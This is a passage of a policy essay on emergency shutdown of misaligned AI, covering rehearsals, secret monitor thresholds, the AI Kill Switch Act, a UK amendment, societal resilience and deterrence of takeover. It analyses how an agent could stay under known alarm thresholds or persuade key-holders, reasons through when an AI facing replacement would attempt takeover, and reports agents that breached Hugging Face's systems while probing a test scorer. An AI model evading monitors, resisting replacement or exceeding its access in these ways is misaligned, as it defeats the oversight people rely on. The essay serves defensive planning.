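The remedy is to rehearse, as Somani and colleagues recommend. The Robot Insurgency exercise needed about a dozen people for two hours, so a large developer could run one like it every few months. For the staff on call, the plan could fit on one page that lists what to stop, who may order it and who decides if that person doesn't answer. A manager can then check whether staff have read the plan by sending a mock alert on a Sunday and timing how long they take to halt a harmless test.

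It is harder to prepare for a crisis unlike the last one. For example, OpenAI's planned list of behaviours that staff must escalate includes the kind of coordination between agents that the company had just seen. The next failure could instead resemble one Gruetzemacher describes, in which people lose control gradually over years as they come to depend on AI and forget how to manage without it. Nothing would trigger an alarm on any particular day, and a circuit-breaker or an on-call engineer would not help much.

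For sudden failures, plans stay useful longer if they assign authority and set defaults instead of prescribing technical steps. OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for pausing and the no-regret options from the exercise both work for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has thought of. Planners can also vary their rehearsals, for example by including one in which a human intruder is responsible rather than the AI.

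### Plans that the AI reads

The warning levels and response classes are published online, so future models will probably learn about them in training. An agent that knows what triggers an alarm could stay just below the threshold, and if it also knows the order of a shutdown, it could prepare for the later steps during the earlier ones.

Gruetzemacher sees an advantage in letting an AI know some of this. An AI considering whether to resist human control may be less likely to try if there is a credible threat that people will shut it down. A plan known only within the government could not have this effect. Deterrence of this kind is speculative, and it could only work on an AI that weighs its chances in that way.

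Planners can borrow a principle from cryptographers, who design systems to stay secure even if an opponent knows everything except the key. They can publish who has authority to order a shutdown, which kinds of event trigger one and how outsiders can report a problem. They can keep secret the exact alarm thresholds, the codes that prove an order is genuine, the location of hidden monitors and the backup means of communication. The secret part belongs on paper or on a machine with no network connection.

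Keeping some details secret has little downside. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a monitor raises an alarm if an agent sends out more than 10 gigabytes of data in a day. An agent that knows this can send 9 gigabytes every day without setting off the alarm. If the monitor instead picks a secret threshold each morning, anywhere between 2 and 10 gigabytes with equal probability, the same agent sets off the alarm on seven days out of eight, on average. The developer can publish this method without weakening it, because only the day's threshold has to stay secret. The drawback is more false alarms, because an honest job that sends 4 gigabytes a day will trigger one on a quarter of days.

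Keeping the steps of a response secret does more harm. Fewer people can rehearse a secret plan or point out its mistakes, and a new employee on the night shift may not have clearance to read it. Courts and legislatures also cannot easily check how officials would use their powers. The harm could be greatest abroad. If one country suddenly cuts its network links and disables machines during an incident, a neighbour that has never seen the plan may think an attack is starting, especially if it is already trying to work out who attacked its own systems. Governments could reduce that danger by telling each other beforehand what such a shutdown would look like from outside, while keeping the codes and thresholds secret.

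## The case for emergency shutdown powers in law, and the case against

A company can decide in advance which of its staff may halt a model. But officials who want to halt it against the company's wishes need legal authority, and legislatures seldom pass a law in the few days an incident may last. Supporters of emergency shutdown powers therefore want governments to have them before a crisis. Opponents doubt that the powers would work and worry about how officials would use them outside emergencies.

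### Two health laws that were ready in 2020

When COVID-19 reached the United States, officials already had two laws they could use immediately. Companies normally need approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a medicine, but Section 564 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress wrote after the anthrax attacks of 2001, lets the FDA authorise an unapproved product in an emergency. The health secretary first declares that circumstances justify emergency use. The FDA then has to find that the disease is serious, that the product may be effective, that its known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks, and that no adequate approved alternative is available. Showing that a product "may be effective" takes much less evidence than the FDA requires for ordinary approval. The secretary started the process on 4 February 2020, and the FDA authorised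 the government's own laboratory test the same day.

The second law, the PREP Act of 2005, limits lawsuits. Once the health secretary issues a declaration, people harmed by a covered vaccine, drug or device mostly can't sue whoever made, distributed or administered it, except for wilful misconduct. They can apply to a federal compensation fund instead. The COVID-19 declaration came in March 2020 and applied from 4 February, so manufacturers could sign contracts without waiting for Congress to decide who would pay for side effects. People who suffered side effects bore much of the cost, because the fund has compensated only a small share of those who applied.

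Acting quickly also led to mistakes. Many state laboratories couldn't get the government's test to work, which set American testing back by weeks. On 28 March the FDA authorised hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, for some hospital patients with COVID-19. It revoked the authorisation on 15 June after concluding that the drug was unlikely to help. The FDA could correct this error within three months because the law allowed it to revoke authorisations.

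These laws are good evidence that it helps to settle early who decides, what they must find first, and how the decision ends. They are weaker evidence for a shutdown power, because they mostly lift restrictions. Nobody had to take an authorised drug, whereas a shutdown order forces a company to stop and takes a service away from its customers.

### The order of June 2026

The US government has already taken AI models out of service without a law written for the purpose. On 12 June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to suspend access by foreign nationals to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order, an export control directive, covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees (Chen, *Anthropic is complying with a government order*, 2026). Anthropic disabled both models for all customers (DiMolfetta, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*,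 2026). The company disputed the rationale and told Reuters that the directive gave no specific details of the security concern (Deccan Chronicle, *US Orders Anthropic To Halt Foreign Access*, 2026).

Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) describes how the order ended. White House officials at first demanded a guarantee that nobody could get around the safeguards on any of Anthropic's frontier models, which security experts said might be impossible. After two weeks of negotiation, the Commerce Department let about 100 vetted American companies, federal agencies and national laboratories use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. It lifted all the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them.

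The episode shows that a government can act within a day if it finds a law that roughly fits. But export law governs who may use a model, not whether it runs. Anthropic could have complied and still let American staff run as many copies as they liked, which would be no help against a misaligned AI.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill to create a dedicated emergency shutdown power. The terms below come from the sponsor's text of U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), dated 13 July.

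The bill, H.R. 9917, would cover companies that sell access to very large AI systems. Developing the system must have taken more than $100 million of computing at American cloud prices, and the company must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt. The secretary of homeland security would revise these definitions every year, so coverage could widen or shrink without another vote in Congress.

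Under the bill, covered companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop running a model, cut off users' access to it, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down, but no one would have to rehearse these steps. The secretary, acting through the director of CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, would have 90 days to write the requirement into a rule. The secretary would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its capabilities or moving dependent operations to an earlier version. CISA's voluntary standards on how to shut a model down aren't due until day 180, so companies might have to comply before they have seen the government's advice.

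The secretary could issue an emergency order after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. There are four kinds:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of damage;
- an AI system concealing a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
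- a loss-of-control scenario, in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

None of them counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing".

Before issuing an order, the secretary would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence but would not need their agreement. The secretary could order anything up to a full shutdown, as long as it was proportionate to the incident. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, tell customers how the order affects them, and confirm that it has complied. Officials would verify compliance by audit or inspection, and the secretary would report to Congress.

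A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. The secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company would also have 60 days from the order to ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review it.

The fine for defying an emergency order could be up to $20 million a day, and for other violations up to $2 million. A company that only just meets the revenue test earns about $1.4 million a day from its models, so the higher fine would be nearly 15 times that. But a company that earned $20 billion a year from its models would take in about $55 million a day, so it might lose more by obeying than by paying the fine. The government could still ask a court to force it to comply, so larger companies would probably obey because of the court rather than the fine.

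In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January, after which it would have to be reintroduced. Its prospects have improved a little, because House Democrats elected Lieu to their fourth-highest post on 18 November and will control the chamber from January. But Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus in September and described President Trump as still opposed to regulation.

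### The Act and the July break-in

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, presents the bill as an answer to two incidents, the Hugging Face break-in and the shutdown of Anthropic's models, which the government carried out "awkwardly" under an export law. The bill's text fits neither incident well. In June the government was worried about what Anthropic's models could do, and nobody had publicly reported any conduct by them that would count as a covered incident. Under the bill, the secretary could not have lawfully ordered a shutdown because of a dangerous ability alone.

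In the July break-in, agents attacked another organisation's systems while still running on their developer's machines. OpenAI sells access to large models and would surely count as a covered company, but most of the agents ran on a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. Broadband Breakfast takes the bill to cover only systems that a company offers to others. The bill's wording is less clear, because the condition about offering a system appears in the definition of a covered company, not in that of a covered system. A court might decide that a company that sells one covered model must be able to shut down its unreleased ones too.

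The exclusion for testing is a bigger obstacle. The agents were taking a hacking test, and OpenAI described the incident as part of an internal evaluation. A government lawyer could argue that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that Hugging Face's servers were not part of one. OpenAI's lawyer could respond that the bill also exempts "other structured testing", a term it does not define. The government might win, but a company that expected to win would have no reason to report the incident.

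If the government's reading is right, OpenAI's deadline depends on when it became aware of the incident, because a company must report a covered incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it.

| Date when OpenAI "became aware" | Report due by | Situation on the day the report was due |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June, first alert | 12 July | Second day of the break-in |
| 5 July, staff find that agents have administrator control | 20 July | A week after Hugging Face locked the agents out |
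| 20 July, OpenAI links the breach to its agents | 4 August | Twelve days after OpenAI shut down the model family |

Even on the earliest date, the secretary might have received the report only after the agents had entered Hugging Face's systems. The secretary would still have had to reach a finding and consult two other officials. A company may report sooner, and officials may learn of an incident in other ways, such as from the victim. But Hugging Face did not know whose agents had attacked it until 20 July. An emergency power meant for fast incidents needs a reporting deadline much shorter than 15 days.

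The Act would apply more easily if the same agents had been a product. Suppose a company rents out 5,000 coding agents and some of them break into a supplier's servers to copy passwords. This is a loss-of-control scenario because nobody intended it, even though it has killed nobody and done little damage. The secretary could order the company to suspend the agents, and the company would have to keep their weights and records for investigators. The secretary could not order the supplier to cancel its stolen passwords, because an order can only go to the covered company. Nor could the secretary issue an order to a thief who ran a stolen copy on a rented server, because the thief would not earn enough from it to meet the Act's threshold of $500 million a year.

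### The British amendment and the government's refusal

In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel tabled UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), which would allow regulations giving a minister "last-resort powers" to shut down a data centre or an AI system running in one. He later told other MPs, on 2 June, that the country needed long-term planning for two types of national emergency: AI and data centres, and climate and nature (Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026)).

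The British minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had caused or contributed to a breach of important computer networks, and that the breach posed a catastrophic risk. Such a risk would include a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services or of severe harm to human life. The minister could therefore act before the worst damage occurred, but only after a breach.

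Sobel's amendment is stronger on preparation than the American bill. Data centres would have to install the equipment needed to obey an order, keep a secure channel to the minister and hold regular emergency exercises. Before reopening, they would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another. The minister would have to explain an order to Parliament within seven days. If officials used their powers to enforce compliance, for example by closing premises, the operator could go to the High Court, which could cancel or change the requirements and award compensation.

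Like the American bill, the amendment would probably not cover an AI used only by its developer, because it applies to systems available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to providers of essential services. In Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*, Andrea Miotti of ControlAI, the campaign group behind the amendment, argues that it would also help if someone were developing superintelligent AI on British soil. That seems doubtful, because an unreleased system would fall outside the definition.

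Eleven other MPs supported the amendment, from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru as well as one independent. The House of Commons debated it on 16 June, along with many other amendments, but never voted on it. Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) reproduces the debate. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) lists the three amendments that MPs did vote on, all of which failed, and records that the bill then passed without a formal vote.

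In September, members of the House of Lords called for a kill switch as a "vital safety net" (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*). The government refused within about a week. It said that blocking a dangerous model inside Britain would do little if people elsewhere could still use it or develop another, according to a BBC report summarised in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026).

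On 19 October the government tabled an amendment of its own. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says its purpose is to learn how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, and that the details will follow in secondary legislation after consultation with industry. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, objects that the clause would give the government very broad discretion to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. The bill had left the Commons in June and was still before Parliament in late October. Its treatment of AI was already unsettled in the summer, when two peers tabled an amendment with the stated purpose of finding out whether the bill's rules for digital services cover AI models (UK Parliament, *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee*, 2026).

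### Laws that inform officials and laws that let them act

Most existing AI incident law only requires companies to report incidents to officials. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the largest models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. New York's RAISE Act will set a limit of 72 hours when it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Neither law lets a state official order a model shut down. California also defines incidents narrowly. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, though a model deceiving its developer to get around controls can count without either. An incident like the July break-in might therefore not have to be reported.

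The European Union's AI Act goes further. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. Since August 2026, the European Commission has also been able to ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and to fine one that refuses. This is the closest thing to a shutdown power in the AI laws now in force. But it covers products on the market, and the procedure is better suited to a dispute lasting weeks than to an incident lasting hours. It's also unclear how useful it would be against copies that a developer runs only for itself.

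In the United States, federal measures remain voluntary or unfinished. On 29 September 2026, leading AI companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that six companies have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The accord may help the companies understand their own systems, but it does not give any official the authority to halt one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed binding rules, including outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and a government power to block risky training. Such a power could prevent a future model from being built, but it is different from the power to stop a model already in use.

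| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What officials could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Receive incident reports; restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Receive incident reports |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Receive incident reports |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Rely on the companies' safety teams and auditors |
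| Amodei's plan | Proposal | Block risky training |
| AI Kill Switch Act | In committee | Receive reports; order a slowdown or shutdown |
| Sobel's amendment | Never voted on; government opposed to a kill switch | Shut down a data centre or an AI system in it |

Congress could also weaken the state laws. The FRONTIER Act, a separate bill on oversight of the largest models, would in its original form stop states from imposing new substantive duties on incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast reports that on 19 November one of the bill's sponsors published a summary of changes that would keep the more protective state laws, but had not yet published new bill text. Kelley (2026) reports in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that another member of Congress wants the bill to include language on containing AI systems.

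### Abuse and error

In *Skynet Panic or Power Grab*, Charles (2026) warns that the AI Kill Switch Act would let the government shut down AI "on a whim". Parts of the bill's text support this worry. It sets no minimum amount of harm for a loss-of-control scenario, and one of its own examples is a system that alters its operating rules without authorisation. A coding agent that changed one of its own settings for one customer might qualify. The secretary who declares the incident also issues the order and hears the first appeal, and can reject the appeal by not answering it. The order has no expiry date. An administration that wanted to punish a company could easily find a small incident among millions of users, then keep the company's product off the market while the courts considered the case.

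Supporters can reply that the order has to be proportionate, so a court should strike down a full shutdown ordered over one changed setting. They can add that the government already has this kind of power and used it in June, when Anthropic received no specific reasons and had to negotiate for more than two weeks. Under the Act, the secretary would have to identify a covered incident and explain it to Congress, and the company would get its first answer within about a week.

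This reply is weaker because the Act does not stop the government from using export law in the same way. An administration that found the new procedure inconvenient could go back to the old one. Congress could fix much of the problem by setting a minimum level of harm for an order and letting the order lapse after, say, seven days unless a judge extends it. In a genuine emergency, officials would rarely lack the evidence to persuade a judge in that time.

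Honest officials will make mistakes too. They might shut down the wrong model because the evidence points to the wrong company, or mistake a human attacker's work for an AI's. The agents first obtained Hugging Face's internal data on 11 July, and two well-staffed companies needed until 20 July to establish whose agents they were. Judging by the health laws, the best protection is a quick way to reverse a decision. The five-day limit for the secretary's answer helps with that, but because silence means refusal, a department overwhelmed by a crisis will leave a wrong order in place. If silence cancelled the order instead, officials would have to review the evidence within the week.

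### Harm to customers

Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, although the order was about foreign nationals. *US export control on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (aspicts) reports that more than 100 cybersecurity leaders urged the government to lift the order, because defenders use these models too and losing them could make networks less safe. Hugging Face's experience in July makes this concern more serious, since its staff needed a capable model to work out what the attackers had done. A shutdown order that removes the best models from everyone during an attack may help the attacker.

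The Act requires the secretary to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure when they write the general rule. Oddly, an actual order only has to be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. That provision doesn't require the secretary to compare the harm the AI is doing with the harm the shutdown would do, which is the comparison that matters to a hospital running on the model. One added sentence could easily require it.

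The bill also lacks the PREP Act's protection from lawsuits. A company that halts its service may break contracts with thousands of customers. It would probably have a good defence if the government had ordered the halt, but a much weaker one if its own engineer had stopped the service because of a false alarm. Fear of lawsuits therefore gives the company a reason to wait for an order, even though letting the engineer act first could save the most time. Congress could protect companies from claims over a shutdown made in good faith while leaving them liable for whatever the AI did before it. If it gave them complete immunity, as the PREP Act nearly does for vaccine makers, customers would bear the losses and companies would have less reason to avoid false alarms.

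### Models that run abroad

The British government objects that a national switch can't stop a model in another country. This is correct, and it matters more to Britain than to the United States because the companies with the strongest models are mostly American. In June an American order cut off users worldwide, including those in Britain, from two models. A British order could not have done that. *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) describes a related criticism, that British firms also need to rely less on foreign technology.

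Supporters of the switch mainly want it to stop an AI that is using computers in Britain to attack someone, whereas the objection treats it as a way of keeping British users away from a dangerous model. Shutting down the computers the AI is using would end that part of the attack even if other copies were running elsewhere. Copies could keep running in a country that lacked this power. How much a shutdown in one country achieves depends on how easily copies can move, which is an empirical question.

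In *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), published by his office, Rep. Ted Lieu argues for the American bill by pointing to unauthorised hacks by advanced closed-weight models, whose developers keep the weights to themselves. An order to an American developer can reach such models wherever the victims are, as long as nobody has stolen the weights. The bill would do much less about open-weight models, because an order to the developer would not reach the copies that other people have downloaded.

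Even if the amendment is rejected, British ministers may still be able to act in an emergency, because Part 4 of the same bill would let them give directions to regulated companies for national security purposes. A minister might try to use that power to close a data centre, much as American officials used export law in June, but the data centre's staff would not have practised closing it.

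## The case for making a shutdown survivable

Even with the legal power to close a data centre and staff who have practised closing it, a minister will hesitate if a hospital keeps its patient records there. Resilience makes every other tool more usable, because officials could order a shutdown sooner and on weaker evidence if hospitals, banks and power companies could get through a week without AI, or without the computers it runs on.

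Suppose, with invented numbers, that a shutdown would cost $400 million and would avert $2 billion of damage if the alarm is real. On average, the shutdown is worth its cost only if the alarm has more than a 20% chance of being real (400 ÷ 2,000). If backups cut the cost to $100 million, that threshold falls to 5%. Evidence usually builds up over hours or days, so responders will probably reach the 5% threshold sooner than they would reach 20%.

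People may not act even when a shutdown would cause little disruption, as OpenAI's on-call staff showed on 27 June. Resilience matters more for larger shutdowns, which stop things that other people need.

Gruetzemacher distinguishes two kinds of resilience. Resilience against the AI means preventing it, however capable it is, from reaching a position where people can no longer regain control. Resilience against the response means keeping people supplied with food and medical care while the network or the power is off. This second kind makes leaders more willing to act, so it matters less for automatic circuit-breakers, which trip without a human decision.

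### What a sudden loss costs

On 19 July 2024, software used by organizations around the world failed without warning. CrowdStrike, an American security company, had sent out a faulty update for Falcon, a program that watches computers for signs of attack, and Windows machines that installed it crashed. *The worst IT catastrophe ever* (Doan and Day, 2024) reports Microsoft's count of 8.5 million affected devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights. The outage also hit large banks, US federal systems and emergency services in several countries, and briefly closed some factories and ports. TechTarget's *Explaining the largest IT outage in history and what's next* puts the cost to Delta Air Lines alone at about $500 million.

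The most detailed measurements come from hospitals. Tully, Rao and colleagues were already scanning American hospitals' internet addresses to look for ransomware attacks when the CrowdStrike outage began (*Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, 2025). They detected disruptions at 759 of the 2,232 hospitals with data, or 34%. They judged that 239 of the 1,098 services that went down directly affected patient care, including fetal monitoring and systems for viewing medical scans. About 58% of disruptions ended within six hours, and about 8% lasted more than two days. The method can't show whether any patients were harmed, and the count may include a few hospitals with unrelated faults.

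The share of machines affected was a poor guide to the damage, because Falcon's customers are mostly large organisations that many other people rely on. Repairs were also slow because, although CrowdStrike soon had a corrected file, staff had to install it in person on many of the machines. Tech Monitor quotes CrowdStrike's chief executive as still promising to help affected customers after the company had restored over 97% of its Windows installations.

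An AI shutdown could easily last longer than the CrowdStrike outage. Nobody had to search the crashed machines for an intruder in that outage, but after an AI incident someone has to confirm that nothing harmful is left before switching the machines back on. A cyberattack is a better comparison in that respect. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*, a commentary on the outage, puts the average time hospitals spend on emergency procedures after a successful attack at more than 24 days, with a cost of $10 million.

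### Dependence on AI in 2026

The harm from a sudden loss of AI is harder to estimate. Tully and colleagues know of no organisation, public or private, that can see in near-real time which of the country's health care systems are working. Officials deciding whether to halt an AI provider would therefore have trouble finding out what the halt would disrupt.

The June 2026 order against Anthropic's two new models was a partial test. The protests from cybersecurity leaders and the early exception for vetted organisations suggest that some important users already needed the models, or at least expected to. But the test was mild, because few customers can have built much around such new models, and they could switch to Anthropic's older models or to a competitor's. Losing every model from one large provider, or losing two providers at once, would reveal much more.

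A hospital may also depend on an AI provider without knowing it, because the company that makes its scheduling software rents a model. If the hospital's laboratory software relies on the same model, both systems will fail when that model is shut down. An organisation can find these dependencies by asking each supplier which models it uses and what happens when they stop. Asking takes little effort, and the organisation can use the answers to decide where to spend money on backups.

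### What organisations can prepare

| Preparation | When it helps | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Manual operation | In almost any shutdown | Staff have forgotten how, or there are too few of them |
| A second AI supplier | One model or provider goes offline | Officials halt every provider, or both suppliers use the same data centre |
| Offline backups | Someone has damaged or locked the data | The copies are old, or the AI altered the data before anyone copied it |
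| Separate communications | The usual network is off, or the AI can read it | Nobody has kept the equipment charged or the contact list current |

Manual operation covers the most situations, but the skills it requires probably decay fastest. Tully and colleagues note that hospitals are often badly prepared for their own emergency procedures, and that using these procedures is associated with more medical errors. Regular practice is therefore worthwhile, and it also guards against a gradual loss of control through overdependence on AI.

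A second AI supplier is useful only if the firm has already tried it, because the same instructions can produce different results from a different model. A firm that sends the second supplier a small share of its work every week will discover these problems before an emergency. The firm also needs backups from several dates, because an agent may have begun altering records weeks before anyone noticed. Separate communications can be as simple as radios and a printed list of telephone numbers, although a global internet shutdown would also disable many telephones.

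Governments have to prepare for shutdowns that no single organisation could withstand. Gruetzemacher thinks food is the easiest place to start because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a catastrophe, though no state has acted on their work. Medicines come next, along with electricity and, in cold countries, winter gas supplies.

### Defences that don't depend on outwitting the AI

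For resilience against the AI, Gruetzemacher proposes that experts list every scenario in which regaining control would be impossible, then remove the conditions that make it impossible. For example, robots could stop working unless people regularly renewed a cryptographic authorisation built into the robots' hardware. After an emergency power cut, a restart could require two people to confirm it in person. This second measure would slow recovery. The CrowdStrike outage lasted so long partly because people had to be physically present at the machines.

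The underlying idea comes from *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, in which the RAND researchers Vermeer and Heitzenrater argue that even a superintelligent AI would be limited by physics, information theory and the difficulty of some computations. They propose building defences on those limits, as security engineers already do against human attackers. In their example, Alice and Bob exchange messages while an AI called AIvan tries to read them. As AIvan gains abilities, from finding stored keys to inventing new physics, Alice and Bob add layers of defence. They move their keys offline, block radio signals with metal shielding, adopt codes designed to resist quantum computers, and finally use a one-time pad.

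A one-time pad shows how a defence can hold against an attacker of any intelligence. Suppose an official sends a data centre a single digit, 1 for "shut down" or 0 for "keep running", and the two sides already share a secret digit chosen by tossing a coin. If the secret digit is 0, the official sends the order unchanged, and if it is 1, the official sends the opposite. An eavesdropper is equally likely to see a 0 or a 1 whichever order the official gave, so intercepting the message doesn't help them work out the order. Every digit of the message needs a fresh secret digit, which someone has to deliver in advance. An AI that controls the line could still reverse the order by flipping the digit, even without being able to read it, so the data centre also needs a separate way to check that nobody has altered the message.

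An AI might find it easier to persuade the people who hold the secret. Vermeer and Heitzenrater reply that persuasion is uncertain and risks detection, and that defenders can require several people to approve an action. If an AI had a 10% chance of persuading each of three people, and their decisions were independent, it would persuade all three only once in 1,000 attempts on average. Anyone who refused could also raise the alarm. But their decisions may not be independent, because one convincing forgery of their manager's voice might fool all three.

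Vermeer and Heitzenrater present this as a hypothesis that still needs testing. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a commentary on their work, objects that people have already beaten several of these safeguards, as when the Stuxnet computer worm reached machines that had no network connection. The commentary also doubts that anyone could protect every weapon, power station and self-driving car in this way. These are good objections to a plan for securing the whole world, but they matter less for the few things a shutdown depends on, such as the channel that carries the order, the physical switch and the restart controls. A government could realistically protect those to a much higher standard than everything else.

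### Fixing software before an attack

If a misaligned AI finds fewer flaws in other people's software, it has fewer places to spread, so responders have less to switch off. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations a powerful model, Claude Mythos Preview, to find and fix flaws in their own software. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* reports that Anthropic considered the model too dangerous to release publicly and gave it to roughly 50 organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and CrowdStrike. The model found thousands of flaws across every major operating system and browser, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years.

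Finding a flaw is only the first step towards fixing it. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that no human has looked at most of the model's findings. Of 27 it discusses, 14 had the wrong severity rating, 13 of them too high, so a team that followed the model's order would have started with the wrong ones. Anthropic's *About this dashboard*, which accompanies its public record of reported flaws, explains that some totals fell in November because many reports were duplicates. The model also turned known flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working attacks in 181 of 250 attempts, so the work is still urgent. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) concludes that restricting access to such models may gain time but probably won't be enough. It expects that AI could eventually favour defenders if governments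 and companies keep investing and coordinate their work.

A more thorough method is to prove that a program is free of a certain kind of fault. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude wrote such proofs for 123 open-source libraries, in a collaboration with the company Theorem. Libraries are code that many programs share, so one flaw can affect many products. Developers had previously tested these libraries by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of odd inputs and watching for a crash. Fuzzing can't try all of the roughly 2^512,000,000 possible inputs of up to 64 megabytes, but a proof covers them all. Experts used to need years for this kind of work, but the project took a few weeks. A separate program checked the proofs, so nobody has to trust Claude's reasoning.

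EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 points at which test programs pass data to the libraries, and that they rule out crashes, memory errors and failed internal checks. The proofs assume that each program runs as a single thread on a RISC-V chip, with a simplified model of Linux. The libraries may still have other bugs.

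Most servers and desktop computers use x86 chips, which are harder to model than RISC-V. On 30 October, the security firm Zellic and its partner V12 published the first machine-checked proof covering a complete Linux program on an x86 chip (Leip, 2026, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*). This removes one obstacle, though verifying one program falls far short of verifying a hospital's whole network.

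The larger difficulty is deciding what to prove. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) point out in *The proof is in the spec* that a proof covers only its own model of the program and statement of what the program should do. A program that never crashes may still accept a stolen password. A proof that a library cannot crash would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from using the credentials they found in July.

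### Whether resilience deters an AI

Gruetzemacher claims that both kinds of resilience also deter a misaligned AI. Resilience against the AI makes a takeover harder to plan. Resilience against the response makes the threat of a shutdown credible, because an AI has little reason to believe that people would order a shutdown that would starve them.

This claim assumes that the AI plans ahead, knows about the defences, estimates its chances reasonably well and prefers some outcome that it can get by cooperating. Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at 100, continued cooperation at 20 and a failed attempt at 0. It will try only if its chance of success is above 20%, so defences that cut its chance from 30% to 10% will deter it. Now suppose it expects its developer to replace it next month with a model that has different aims. Cooperation may then be worth nothing to it, in which case it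 would attempt a takeover even with a 1% chance of success. Gruetzemacher concedes that a system that expects to be replaced soon may take significant risks.

Deterrence also does not prevent accidents or stop agents whose aims are narrower than power. The agents in July were mainly trying to learn how a test's scorer worked, and a national food reserve would not have changed their plans. It seems best to judge resilience by how much harm it prevents and to treat any deterrence as a bonus.

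### Cost, delay and false comfort

Spare staff, second suppliers and printed procedures cost money every year, and a competitor that does without them can charge less. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* answers by looking for "no regret" investments, which benefit society whether or not a new risk materialises. Most of the preparations in the table qualify, because they also help after a storm, a faulty update or a ransomware attack. If a hospital has a 5% chance each year of an attack costing $10 million, and its preparations would avert 40% of that loss, they are worth $200,000 a year before anyone considers AI. (The 5% and the 40% are invented.)

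A hospital that prepares for a shutdown makes it easier for officials to halt a dangerous AI, but most of that benefit goes to other people. Hospitals and banks will therefore tend to prepare less than the public needs. Governments could fund or require the extra preparation. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that countries should treat resilience as a core part of their competitive AI strategy, an argument that may appeal more to governments worried about falling behind.

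A stronger objection, raised in the commentary on Vermeer and Heitzenrater's work, is that repeated security reviews could take years, which is too long if AI improves quickly. Some measures are that slow, such as replacing the hardware in robots or building up food reserves, but others are quicker. An organisation can print a contact list this week and try out a second supplier within a few months. AI has also made proofs much faster to write, although the owners of old equipment still have to install the corrected software.

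False confidence in a fallback may do the most damage. A company that believes it has a fallback may hand more of its work to AI, and a minister who believes a shutdown is harmless may order one too readily. Organisations can test their fallback by switching the AI off in one department on an ordinary day and recording what stops. This test is too easy, because most staff can manage for a day. Hospitals recovering from a cyberattack have to keep going for more than three weeks, with tired staff and a growing backlog.

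## The case that only prevention works

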